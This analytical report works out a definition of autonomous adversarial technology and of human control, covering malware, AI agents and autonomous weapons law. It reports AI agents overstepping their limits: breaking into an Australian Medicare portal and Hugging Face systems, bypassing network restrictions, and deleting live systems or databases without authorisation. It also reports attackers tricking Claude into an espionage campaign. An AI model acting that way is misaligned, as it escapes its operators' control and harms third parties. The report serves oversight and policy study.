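# Defining autonomous adversarial technology: software or hardware that works against human interests without human control

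## What is autonomous adversarial technology?

Autonomous adversarial technology is software or hardware that works against people's interests without human control. Engineers, arms-control negotiators, security analysts and lawyers have each addressed part of this idea, mostly in separate literatures and with different terms.

PlugX is a piece of malware, that is, software that people write or deploy to harm or intrude on computers, networks or their users. In the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*, officials state that the Chinese government paid a hacking group known as Mustang Panda to develop one version of it. That version, which dates from 2019 or 2020, is a worm: it copies itself from machine to machine without a person's help, in this case by way of USB drives. At some point, TechSpot reported, the hackers abandoned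 the server through which they gave it commands, and it went on spreading. Aimé and Meslay (2024), in *Unplugging PlugX*, describe how they took over the server's internet address in September 2023 and received calls from hundreds of thousands of addresses within weeks. SecurityWeek put the total after six months at more than 2.5 million, with 90,000 to 100,000 still calling in each day. (An internet address is not the same thing as a computer, so the number of infected machines is less certain.)

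In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, detected a spying campaign that it attributes with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that people chose roughly thirty targets and tricked Claude into taking part. Claude then did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and the people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign.

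In June 2026, OpenAI gave an AI system an internal test task of finding information online about public spending on medicines. The system ran into blocks and, without being told to, broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics, according to Live Science's *'Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it'*. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that the company's models "took actions we did not intend".

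This report groups cases by who was in charge while the harm was happening. By that test, the worm and the Medicare break-in belong together, and the spying campaign is excluded because its human users were steering it. Sorting by technical sophistication would instead group the two AI cases and separate them from the worm, which follows a fixed routine. Sorting by whether somebody wanted the harm would group the worm with the spying campaign and leave out the Medicare break-in.

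### A provisional definition

A technology is autonomous and adversarial, on a first attempt, when four things are true of it:

- It is an artefact: software, hardware or both. People and animals do not count, even those trained to fight.
- It selects its own activity or keeps that activity going by itself.
- The activity has an effect, or an aim, against people's interests.
- No human controls that activity.

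Some of this wording is deliberately loose. "Selects or keeps going" covers the worm, which selects very little. "Effect or aim" leaves open whether a machine must in some sense be trying to do harm or whether causing harm is enough. "Adversarial" has its everyday meaning of working against someone's interests. In machine learning, it instead describes inputs that people craft to fool a model.

Human control is people's ability to direct a system and to stop it in time, whether or not they use that ability. Human intervention is the act of directing, approving, changing or stopping what the system does. A supervisor who watches a machine and has a working stop button has control, even if they never intervene.

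The spying campaign does not meet the fourth condition. PlugX met it only until September 2023, when the researchers acquired the server's address. Aimé and Meslay warn that anyone who holds this address can send commands to the infected machines. The Medicare case is harder to classify. OpenAI gave no order to break in and says it noticed the activity only in August, but it could presumably have stopped the test if anyone had noticed sooner.

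### Neighbouring terms

"Autonomous adversarial technology" is not an established term. The closest phrase in commercial use is probably "autonomous adversarial agents". *Autonomous Adversarial Agents*, a page by the security vendor Deepwatch, uses it for AI systems that simulate or carry out cyberattacks without continuous human intervention. That includes many systems that people direct and supervise, including tools that a company uses to test its own network. The definition therefore has to come from related terms with more settled meanings.

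"Rogue AI" is the loosest term and the one journalists use. Official definitions usually describe an "autonomous weapon" as one that can select and engage targets without further human input after a person activates it. Such a weapon may do exactly what its commander wants. "Autonomous malware" is malicious software that picks its own targets or methods, such as a worm that uses an AI model to choose its next step.

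"Loss of control" has the largest research literature of the four terms, and it covers a very wide range of events. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the wording of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, in which general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *Signals in the Noise* (2026) counts even a chatbot that gets round one of its guardrails as technically a loss-of-control event, and quotes a policy practitioner who calls the term "poorly defined to date".

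Loss of control also overlaps with autonomous adversarial technology, but the two are not the same. PlugX, for example, contains no general-purpose AI, so the international report's wording excludes it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) distinguishes active loss of control, where AI systems circumvent or oppose oversight, from passive loss of control, where people hand over important decisions because they trust the system or because competitors are doing it. The passive kind need not be adversarial. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it.

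### The basic concepts

"Autonomous" is the hardest part of the term to define. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) describes one common usage, in which automatic machines respond mechanically to their surroundings, automated ones follow more complex rules, and autonomous ones can in some way learn. *CAI Fluency* (2025), a framework for AI in cybersecurity, instead distinguishes automated systems, which carry out predefined tasks, from autonomous ones, which adapt to situations they weren't programmed for. *Autonomy at Levels for Spacecraft* (2025) uses the example of a robot vacuum cleaner. It does the same job as an ordinary vacuum cleaner, but its autonomy replaces a person's direction about when and where to clean.

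These distinctions are hard to apply to real machines. The Samsung SGR-1, a sentry gun, finds targets by itself with motion detectors, but its trigger is not autonomous. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the philosophers Lundgren and Wood (2026) treat autonomy as a matter of degree and set a low threshold for it. They define an autonomous system as a machine-based system that, once activated and if working properly, can identify and pursue processes without human input at the time, to further a goal that its human deployer set.

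It is safer to leave off the clause about the deployer's goal and call a system autonomous if, once activated, it chooses and carries out steps without human input at the time. The clause makes sense for weapons, but part of the question here is whether an abandoned worm or a straying AI still serves its deployer's goal. "Chooses" does not imply free will. Lundgren and Wood insist that machines only execute processes, and that machine autonomy means only acting without someone's immediate direction.

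An AI agent is an AI model that takes a series of actions towards a goal using tools, such as a web browser, a means of running code or a set of passwords. Unlike a plain chatbot, which stops after producing text, an agent uses the result of each step to choose the next, so its plan can change. The operator is the person or organisation that starts a system and is responsible for it. Operators can be hard to identify. The Decoder's *An AI agent got its code rejected* reports that an agent published an attack on the character of Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer software developer, after he turned down its code. Shambaugh writes in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that its operator later came forward anonymously.

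Engineers often describe the human's role in relation to a "loop", the cycle of observing, deciding and acting. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) defines three versions of this role. With a human in the loop, the system takes no action until a person approves it, which suits slow decisions such as planning a flight path. A human on the loop receives status updates and gives guidance while the system acts independently. With the human out of the loop, the system observes and acts alone, perhaps after some initial guidance.

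Writers do not keep to these definitions. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes hackers as "in the loop" because they set the targets and reviewed the stolen data, though AI did much of the work between those steps. By the aerospace definition, those hackers were at most on the loop. *Humanwashing* (2026) argues that putting a human in, on or next to "the loop" communicates little about what control or oversight that human has. The labels are useful shorthand for how a system is supposed to be supervised, but they are poor evidence that a human controls it.

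The remaining terms describe how the harm comes about. Misuse means that a person uses a technology to cause harm on purpose, while an accident is harm that nobody intended. According to Computer Weekly, the international safety report also treats malicious use separately from malfunction and loss of control. Misalignment, one of several causes of accidents, is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developer or operator intended. It can lead to an unsanctioned action, which the operator neither ordered nor permitted.

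It is debatable how much of an agent's bad conduct comes from misalignment and how much from sloppy instructions. Loris Degioanni, founder of the security company Sysdig, told Live Science that much of what people call agent autonomy is agents "filling in the blanks we leave for them". That may well explain the break-in in the Medicare case, but it would not mean that anyone had control over it.

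### What a good definition must do

Lundgren and Wood want a base definition of autonomous adversarial technology, a shared starting point to which people can add detail for a particular purpose. They use dogs to show how definitions vary with purpose. A geneticist wants to define a yellow Labrador by its place in the animal kingdom and the characteristics of three genes, while a hunter wants to define it as a dog that people traditionally use to retrieve hunted birds. For man-made things, Lundgren and Wood lean towards choosing a definition for its usefulness, since artefacts have no natural boundaries to discover and technology keeps changing.

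They set six requirements for the definition. Three are that it be as accurate as possible, broadly useful, and acceptable to both scientists and non-scientists. These three conflict, because an exact account of the computations inside an AI agent would be little help to a diplomat. The other three are forms of neutrality, and they matter more here.

A definition should not prejudge the debate. Some scholars count a weapon as autonomous only if it can learn during use. Such a weapon could hardly pass the testing that the law of war requires, so this definition settles in advance whether autonomous weapons are legal. Similarly, if "adversarial" required malice, whether the Medicare break-in counts would depend on a dispute about machine minds. The Australian government's interest in the break-in does not depend on that dispute.

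A definition of autonomous adversarial technology should not depend on whether the technology exists yet, or limit it to one use. It should therefore not cover only future superhuman AI, or only cyberattacks.

The British Ministry of Defence wrote the standard example of a definition that excludes its author's own equipment. Its 2017 doctrine on unmanned aircraft described autonomous systems as "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which no machine at the time came close to doing. In the same document, the ministry stated that the United Kingdom had no fully autonomous weapon systems and no intention of developing them. That statement would be much harder to make under the broader definition in general use, which includes missile interceptors and even landmines. Lundgren and Wood infer that the ministry had a political aim in choosing its wording, which clearly narrowed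 the definition's scope. The ministry softened the definition in 2022.

The example also exposes a weakness in their approach. If a good definition is one that serves a purpose, then a definition written to keep a ministry's weapons off the list could qualify. They answer that the people with a stake in a definition should draft it together and be open about their political aims. That offers little protection where one party drafts alone. A more practical safeguard is to test any proposed wording against known cases, see which ones it excludes, and ask who owns them. An AI developer could easily repeat the British manoeuvre. Every agent starts from a task, tools and access that some person supplied, so if a definition treated supplying them as control, none of the developer's agents would count as uncontrolled.

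### Who needs the definition

The most immediate use of a definition is in incident reporting. OpenAI told the Australian government about the Medicare break-in on 10 September 2026, nearly three months after it happened, in an email to a public-facing mailbox, according to ITPro. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) lists disclosure standards among the open questions after several incidents in which AI models took actions that no one had specifically authorised. A duty to report must specify which incidents it covers. A duty limited to thefts of personal data would have missed the Medicare case, because the portal held only aggregate statistics, but one that covered every unsanctioned action would overwhelm the authorities with trivial reports.

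Lawmakers face the same choice when they set thresholds. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes a search through writing about AI, and then through defence, aviation and nuclear safety, for a definition of loss of control that policymakers could apply. The search found no definitive answer. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* deliberately uses a narrow definition to reserve emergency measures for catastrophes. None of the three opening cases would meet it.

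The phrase "no human control" could become an excuse for avoiding liability. AI systems are not legal persons, and criminal liability commonly depends on knowledge and intent, so existing law is an awkward fit for a break-in by an AI agent. Joanna Smykowski, a New York attorney, told Live Science that she doubts a company can avoid responsibility by saying that the AI acted on its own. A workable definition has to describe who could steer or stop the machine and let the courts decide who is liable for it.

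Defenders need the definition because different cases require different remedies. Anthropic responded to the spying campaign by banning the attackers' accounts, which works only when there are human operators to cut off. Nobody was controlling PlugX, but it still accepted commands, so French police and the security company Sekoia led an operation to send it an instruction to delete itself. Under nine court warrants, the US Department of Justice and the FBI removed it from about 4,258 American computers and networks. An agent that strays from its task requires limits set in advance: restricted access, human approval for sensitive actions, an automatic stop, and logs that do not rely on the agent's own account of its actions.

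## What counts as the absence of human control?

Every machine can be traced back to human designers, even an AI system built by another AI system. The fourth condition of the provisional definition, that no human controls the activity, therefore has to specify at which stage of the machine's existence people are absent.

### Six points at which a person can be present

A person can be present or absent at six points:

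- Design: people write the software, build the hardware or train the model.
- Choice of goal: a person decides what the system is for, or gives it a task.
- Release: a person switches the system on or lets it loose.
- Choice of target and means: a person decides what the system acts on, and how.
- Approval of each act: a person agrees to each step before the system takes it.
- Ability to notice and stop: a person can find out what the system is doing and halt it in time.

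The PlugX worm, the spying campaign and the Medicare break-in compare as follows.

| Point | PlugX, while abandoned | Spying campaign | Medicare break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Hackers | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Choice of goal | Hackers | Attackers | OpenAI |
| Release | Hackers | Attackers | OpenAI |
| Choice of target and means | Hackers fixed the means in advance; nobody picked the machines | Attackers picked the targets; Claude did most of the work | Nobody |
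| Approval of each act | Nobody | Attackers, at a few decision points | Nobody |
| Ability to notice and stop | Nobody | Attackers, and also Anthropic | OpenAI, had it noticed sooner |

People designed, tasked and released all three, so human involvement at those stages does not separate the cases. Human approval of each act is also a poor test, because hardly any machine has it. Nobody approves each adjustment that a thermostat makes, and it would be odd to call the thermostat uncontrolled. Weapons definitions usually require that no human chooses the target, but a person who has left that choice to a machine may still be able to stop the machine.

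The ability to notice what a system is doing and stop it matters most for control because it still works when the system does something nobody foresaw. Someone who can stop a system can usually redirect it too, if only by restarting it with different instructions.

A person's involvement at one point can make up for their absence at another. An engineer who cuts off an agent's internet access before starting it has already decided much about its targets and means, even though nobody will approve its individual steps. Describing a system as "under human control" therefore gives little information unless the description specifies what people controlled. OpenAI chose the goal of the Medicare test but nobody chose the means, so someone could truthfully say either that people controlled the test or that they didn't. Statutory phrases such as "no meaningful human oversight" are ambiguous in the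 same way.

### "Did not" and "could not"

A system can run without human intervention and still be under human control. On a long flight, pilots may leave the autopilot alone for hours, but they still control the aircraft because they are watching and can take over. The abandoned PlugX worm also ran without intervention, but it lacked human control because nobody could intervene.

Some cases are harder to classify. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests bypassed network restrictions and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. No human directed the individual steps, according to *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up.

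One reading is that OpenAI could have kept control and did not. AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* holds that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face breach, and reports that security practitioners largely blame companies for skipping basic precautions. The other reading is that OpenAI had no control during the breach, because nobody there had noticed it and so nobody could stop it. The dates support this second reading. According to the Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, the agents compromised Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI detected suspicious internal activity on 19 July.

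These readings are compatible because they concern different dates. OpenAI could have isolated the agents better before the tests began, but with the monitoring it had, it could not have stepped in on 12 July. A definition should use the later date. If precautions that somebody might have taken earlier counted as control, nearly every system would be under control, since its operator could always have declined to release it.

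One drawback of this choice is that a company can cause an absence of control by not monitoring its agents. That is a good reason to hold the company liable, but it doesn't change who could have stopped the agents at the time. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that ending this activity does not demonstrate that people will keep control of more capable agents.

### How fast a person has to be

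Whether somebody could have intervened depends largely on time. A person has control over a particular harm only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to take effect < time to harm.

Suppose an AI agent told to save electricity runs the cooling in a vaccine warehouse. One day it shuts down the compressors, and the vaccines will spoil in 90 minutes. The warehouse sends a status report every 30 minutes, so the engineer on duty may learn of the shutdown up to 30 minutes late. The engineer then needs 20 minutes to check the report and decide to override the agent, and the backup cooling needs another 25 minutes to take effect. The engineer has control because this takes at most 30 + 20 + 25 = 75 minutes, which leaves 15 minutes before the vaccines would spoil.

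At night the same engineer is asleep at home and needs 45 minutes instead of 20. In the worst case, the cooling now returns after 30 + 45 + 25 = 100 minutes, ten minutes after the vaccines spoil. Human control is therefore absent at night, even though the agent and the override are the same as in the daytime.

If the shutdown comes at a random moment, the engineer waits an average of 15 minutes for a report, which brings the average total down to 85 minutes. The engineer succeeds whenever the report arrives within 20 minutes of the shutdown, which happens two times in three. Few people would call that control over a stock of vaccines, which is why official definitions so often include the word "reliably". Sending a report every ten minutes would cut the worst case to 80 minutes and restore control without changing the agent.

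Faster reporting is not always enough. If the vaccines spoiled in 40 minutes, the daytime engineer could not save them even with instant notice, because deciding and restarting together take 45 minutes. Only a restriction set in advance, or a rule that the agent must ask before it touches the compressors, would then protect the stock.

The Hugging Face breach fits this pattern. It lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI first detected it six days after it ended. Quick action on 19 July therefore could not have prevented that breach, although it might have prevented others.

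In a test that month by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. The institute ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of detecting unusual data transfers, and it found no real-world harm, according to Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*. That hour covers the time needed to decide to intervene and for the intervention to take effect, but the time before detection also matters when judging whether humans had control.

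The same opinion piece proposes a standard for military systems under which accountable people must be able to prevent, interrupt or contain consequential actions outside a system's authorised scope, within the time that the mission requires. In its hypothetical example, an operator suspends a logistics system's authority to redirect shipments. The main screen confirms the order, but a second software agent keeps issuing changes through a separate service, and the stop takes effect only when that activity ends.

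### How official definitions differ

The 2025 International AI Safety Report describes loss of control as a scenario in which general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) points out that this wording leaves open whether an event counts if people could regain control, but only with great difficulty and at great cost. The 2026 edition of the report resolves this by requiring that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible".

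The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which helps developers comply with the AI Act, has no such requirement. It refers to risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The rest of the passage, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025), lists possible sources of these risks, including misalignment, deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in the model's goals.

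Read literally, the Code covers events that have already happened. Stix and colleagues cite a coding agent that wiped a company's production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. The International AI Safety Report's wording excludes this incident because regaining control was simple. Stix and colleagues doubt that the Code should cover such cases either, because it treats loss of control as a "systemic risk", a category that requires a significant impact on the EU market.

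Under the September 2026 definition from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, human control is absent when people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an AI system that acts autonomously. The wording comes from the panel's brief on the Hugging Face breach, according to its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

The "or" in both the EU and the UN wording can be read in two ways. A system that nobody can steer but anybody can switch off counts as outside human control if losing any one of the three abilities is enough, but not if people must lose all three. Stix and colleagues read the Code as requiring the loss of only one, since they treat a failure to direct the model as sufficient. Whether the Medicare break-in counts depends on the reading, because OpenAI had failed to direct its system but could presumably have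 shut it down.

A definition by the research organisation RAND, which Stix and colleagues also quote, refers to situations where human oversight "fails to adequately constrain" a general-purpose AI system. Oversight can fail because the overseer had no means of acting or because the overseer was absent. The UN panel's "cannot" is clearer than RAND's wording, which doesn't distinguish between humans who could not control the system and humans who did not.

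### Active and passive loss of control

In active loss of control, a system works against oversight. A developer can cause this deliberately by designing the system to resist interference. Passive loss of control happens when people hand decisions over to systems. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* explains that these decisions can eventually become too complex or opaque for anyone to check.

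*Signals in the Noise* describes how people lose control of agents in an ordinary workplace. As agents prove useful, their operators review the output less critically, lose track of what the agents have done, and gradually give up decisions they never meant to give up. To detect this, an investigator has to watch the operators as well as the agents.

In passive loss, people who do not check a system gradually lose the ability to check it. A manager who approves an agent's purchases without looking at them for a month could have checked them. After two years, the manager may no longer know which suppliers are normal, and the colleague who did know may have left. The stop button still works, but noticing a problem now takes perhaps a month instead of an hour. Stix and colleagues call loss of control a potentially "creeping problem" because there may be no single day on which control ended.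 Barrett and colleagues find a similar contrast in the literature between quick, open takeovers and the slow accumulation of weaknesses.

### Degrees of loss

Because existing definitions disagreed, Stix and colleagues built a scale from the events researchers describe. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fit at least one of four official definitions. Twelve were concrete enough for them to estimate an economic cost.

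They compare scenarios along two axes. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which includes both preventing the system from doing anything further and halting the process that it has already begun. Their comparison is with a row of falling dominoes: interrupting the harm means stopping the row partway, not standing the fallen pieces up again. The scale has three degrees:

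- Deviation is an event that causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. The wiped database belongs here.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. Eight of the twelve scenarios fall into this group.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction. The other four scenarios belong here.

The line between deviation and bounded loss is a cost of about $1.4 billion. It comes from a 2011 risk assessment by the US Department of Homeland Security, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused losses of at least $1 billion; the higher figure allows for inflation. To plot the scenarios, Stix and colleagues convert each cost into a score from 0 to 100:

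score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion).

The $1.4 billion line scores 62. The least costly of the twelve scenarios, at $30 billion, scores about 71, and extinction, which they price at $550 trillion, scores 100.

Because no concrete scenario falls below the line, they infer that deviation is not loss of control. This inference is weak because researchers write scenarios about the disasters that worry them, so a shortage of small disasters in the literature is poor evidence about what the term means. The practical argument is better. Officials may stop listening if they hear "loss of control" every time an agent makes an unauthorised purchase.

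The two axes also give less information than they appear to, because Stix and colleagues use the same cost estimate for both. Each scenario therefore gets the same score for severity and persistence. They accept that the two can differ but consider them close enough for these twelve cases. The two would be further apart for PlugX, which kept spreading after its makers had abandoned it. That suggests high persistence, but the damage it did in that period was probably modest.

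More importantly, the scale ranks consequences. It would class an agent that nobody could stop as a deviation if the agent wasted only $500 worth of electricity before it ran out of work, even though human control was completely absent. Severity is a sensible basis for deciding which events deserve an emergency response, but it doesn't indicate whether anyone was in control.

### Control as setting and achieving goals

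In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Ze Shen Chin and colleagues object that most writers on the subject never explain what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. Under this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it will happen anyway, and a lottery winner does not control the lottery, because luck is not reliable.

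An "entity" is whatever sets the goals, such as a person, a company or a government, and a "system" is whatever the entity uses to achieve them. Chin and colleagues define a function f(g, s) that returns "yes" if system s can reliably achieve goal g. An entity is in control of g if it has some system s for which f(g, s) = yes. Control is therefore relative to a goal. For example, a delivery company can control whether parcels arrive on time without controlling how each driver takes a corner.

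They set four conditions for being in control:

- The entity can set goals and change them. A tourist who refuses to leave a blocked road to the airport loses the flight, and then the holiday.
- The system has a working control loop, in which it senses what is going on, decides what to do and intervenes, over and over. These steps correspond to the times to notice, decide and take effect in the warehouse.
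- The system has "requisite variety", a term from the cybernetics pioneer Ross Ashby for enough capacity to deal with whatever disturbs it. A heater needs enough power for a blizzard, and a thermostat that measured the temperature once a year would be useless however strong the heater.
- The goals of the system's parts are sufficiently aligned with those of the whole. The delivery company needs drivers who also want the parcels to arrive.

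The third condition distinguishes intrinsic variety, which is what a system can do, from effective variety, which is what it will do. This complicates the difference between "did not" and "could not". A heater powerful enough to warm the room has the intrinsic variety to do so, but it lacks the effective variety if someone has configured it never to run at full power. Chin and colleagues hold that only effective variety counts towards control.

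The ability to stop a system should count as human control only if there is a realistic prospect that someone would use it when they saw the need. A supervisor with a working stop button may have strict orders never to press it, or may face so many alarms that he ignores them all. It seems wrong to credit him with control in either case, because he would not stop the machine whatever it did. Pilots who leave the autopilot alone do have control, because they would take over if they saw the aircraft descending towards a mountain.

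On this account, control means getting what one set out to get, so people can lose control without any machine gaining it. Breaking any one of the four conditions is enough. A court that receives more AI-generated fake evidence than it can examine has lost some control over its verdicts because the disturbances exceed its capacity, even though no AI system runs the court. Workers who rely on AI for long enough may lose the skill to make decisions themselves, which also reduces their capacity to handle disturbances.

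*Signals in the Noise* describes a more sudden example. In December 2025, a coding agent fixing a routine bug at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, decided that the most efficient solution was to delete the live system and rebuild it. The resulting outage left people without the service for 13 hours but gave the agent no power over anything.

This explains much that definitions about escaping AI systems miss, but it is too broad to serve as the test for autonomous adversarial technology. Chin and colleagues accept that, as they define it, the potential for loss of control has existed for a long time. Their examples include a truck driver with the sun in his eyes. In the fake evidence case, the court has lost control of its verdicts, but a forger may have directed the AI system at every step. The condition is that no human controls the machine's activity, so it isn't met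 if anyone does, including the forger.

### Yampolskiy's four types of control

In 2020, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy distinguished four types of control over AI by how much a system interprets its orders. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* describes them. To illustrate them with the vaccine warehouse, suppose the manager tells the agent to cut the electricity bill.

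Under explicit control, the agent follows the order literally and switches everything off, including the cooling. Under implicit control, it applies common sense and keeps the vaccines cold. Under intention-based control, which Yampolskiy calls "aligned", it works out what the manager probably wants, perhaps a lower bill with no disruption to staff, and moves some of the work to hours when electricity is cheap. Under delegated control, it acts without waiting for an order, based on its own belief about what the manager would approve of.

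Yampolskiy argues that safety and control conflict. Explicit control is dangerous because literal obedience can do damage, and it is sometimes impossible, since no system can fully obey the order "disobey me". Full delegation avoids bad orders but leaves people with no control. Between these extremes, discretion that makes the system less likely to carry out a foolish order also makes its behaviour harder to predict. He concludes that people cannot fully control a system with any real autonomy, because reliable control requires predicting what the system will do.

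The last step doesn't follow if control includes the ability to stop a system. A player who can't predict a chess program's next move can still turn off the computer. All four types concern how a system interprets instructions, not whether anyone can halt it. The evidence review itself separates control from alignment. A system that robustly pursues what its developers intend will remain controllable, but adequate safety measures might also keep a system that pursues something else under control.

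However, an engineer who can predict an agent's normal behaviour will notice a strange action sooner than one who can't.

### Whether people ever had control

Some critics reject the idea of losing control. Chin and colleagues cite Lee, who argued in 2021 that people never had control of such systems and so could not lose it. They also discuss the social theorists Watson and Brezovec, who hold that nobody can command a complex system from outside; an outsider can only "perturb" it and should try to work with its internal logic.

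Chin and colleagues reply that this is largely a disagreement about framing. Watson and Brezovec recommend observing how a system works and shaping the conditions around it instead of controlling it, but this is already close to control as *Reframing AI Loss of Control* defines it. A shepherd with a dog can get a flock into the right field without directing each sheep. No one has absolute control, since any plan can fail and no system can cope with every disturbance. If that meant nobody had any control, there would be no way to describe the difference between a shepherd whose flock is in the field and one whose flock is on the motorway.

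This is a good answer to the claim that control must be total, but it does not help with a system that nobody could steer or stop from the moment of its release. If a programmer released a worm that accepts no commands and has no off switch, no one would lose control of it, because no one would ever have had any. The critics are right about such a case, so the definition should avoid the word "loss". The wording "No human controls that activity" covers both a worm that its makers abandoned and one that they could never have recalled.

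## Do weapons that choose their own targets qualify?

The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that warships have used against incoming missiles and aircraft since 1980. According to Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, during an engagement it searches, detects, evaluates threats, tracks, fires and assesses the result without operator input. Weapons like this are the main hardware case for the definition. Diplomats have argued for more than a decade over how to describe them, particularly over the words "without human intervention".

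### The American definition

Under the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, a weapon system is autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Engaging a target means attacking it. The definition explicitly includes supervised weapons, which an operator can override but which can fire without an operator's input. A Phalanx therefore counts as autonomous even while its crew is watching it and can switch it off.

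The 2012 version of the directive referred to a "human operator", and the 2023 version has only "operator". Sari, a professor of international law, points out that the directive defines an operator as a person, so the change does not allow one machine to supervise another. The directive has a separate class of semi-autonomous weapons, which are meant to attack only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

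All of this concerns intervention rather than control, a distinction that *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022) also makes. Many weapons that are autonomous by the American definition fail the fourth condition of the provisional definition because someone can stop them.

### The UN wording of September 2026

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons bans or restricts weapons considered indiscriminate or excessively injurious. Its 128 member states agreed on a non-binding text about lethal autonomous weapons overnight on 4 September 2026 (Reuters, *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*). The expert group that wrote the text had held 30 days of formal meetings over three years, according to its chair, Robert in den Bosch (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*,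 an automatic transcript of a preparatory session).

Paragraph 25 of the text, as quoted by Lundgren and Wood, describes the weapons as "capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target, and thereby causing loss of life, with no "intervention by a human being operating the system".

Delegations changed most of this definition during negotiations. A 2025 draft, quoted in Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, covered weapons that can "select and engage a target" without intervention by a "human user". By December 2025, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025) used the verbs "identify, select, and engage". Adding "identify" narrows the class if a weapon has to do all three by itself. That could exclude landmines, which select their victims crudely but hardly identify them.

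Countries disagreed about the word "lethal" until the last week of the talks. In the United Nations transcript *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), South Korea asks for the opening sentence to mention lethal force or causing death. Panama had argued earlier in the same session that "lethal" has no legal basis in the law of war, which protects civilians from injury as well as death. The agreed sentence mentions loss of life, but in a United Nations transcript from the end of the talks, the chair said that "is capable of" applies to everything after it and that the purpose a weapon was designed for is irrelevant. A weapon that could kill people therefore counts even when it only destroys an empty truck.

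Lundgren and Wood consider this far too broad. Debris from a missile interceptor can fall on a town and kill people, so even a system designed only to hit objects is capable of a lethal engagement. Campaigners had the opposite complaint, and Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots told Reuters that states had "substantially diluted" the text in the final hours.

The agreed text also requires "control and human judgment" to ensure that use of these weapons complies with the law of war. This requirement is consistent with the text's definition of the weapons by the absence of intervention only if intervention and control are different things. Turkey made this distinction explicit, stating for the record that it does not read the text as requiring constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use.

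On 21 November 2026, the treaty's review conference in Geneva gave the experts two years to develop an international instrument. They may also recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* notes that the treaty works by consensus, so any country can block an agreement. The chair called paragraph 25 a "working characterization", and its wording may well change again.

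### A category of targets or a particular one

Paragraph 25 makes an exception for weapons that attack a specific target, or a "specific group of targets", that people have chosen. Delegations had in mind "fire-and-forget" systems, such as a missile that guides itself after launch. The chair explained that the people planning or carrying out the attack must themselves determine the group, such as a particular formation of vehicles. If they choose only a category, such as enemy tanks, and the machine picks which tanks to hit, the exception does not apply.

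The usual assumption is that most autonomous weapons search an area for something that matches a target profile supplied by the operator. Sari concludes that even a genuinely autonomous weapon does not select its targets entirely by itself, and that a definition should focus on how the operator and the machine divide the work.

The exception for specific targets also exposes a gap in the provisional definition. A homing missile in flight is an artefact, keeps itself going and threatens the crew of the ship ahead. If nobody can stop it, it literally meets all four conditions. The definition should exclude it, because an officer chose that ship as its target. When a person has chosen the specific target, it makes more sense to say that a human is directing the harm, even if it is too late to prevent it.

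Ireland pointed out a limit to this, which is that the operator's assessment of the target becomes more outdated the longer a weapon operates and the more territory it covers. An officer may identify a column of tanks at noon, but by evening the tanks may have left and a convoy of refugees may be on the same road. Brazil proposed wording that would tie the exception to the time and circumstances of the attack, and several delegations supported it.

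Sari reaches a similar conclusion about the law of war, which requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective. He argues that this duty applies to the actual person or object the weapon attacks, so an operator who has chosen only a category of target cannot fully meet it when switching the weapon on. He reads the International Committee of the Red Cross as suggesting that the operator must meet the duty in full before launch.

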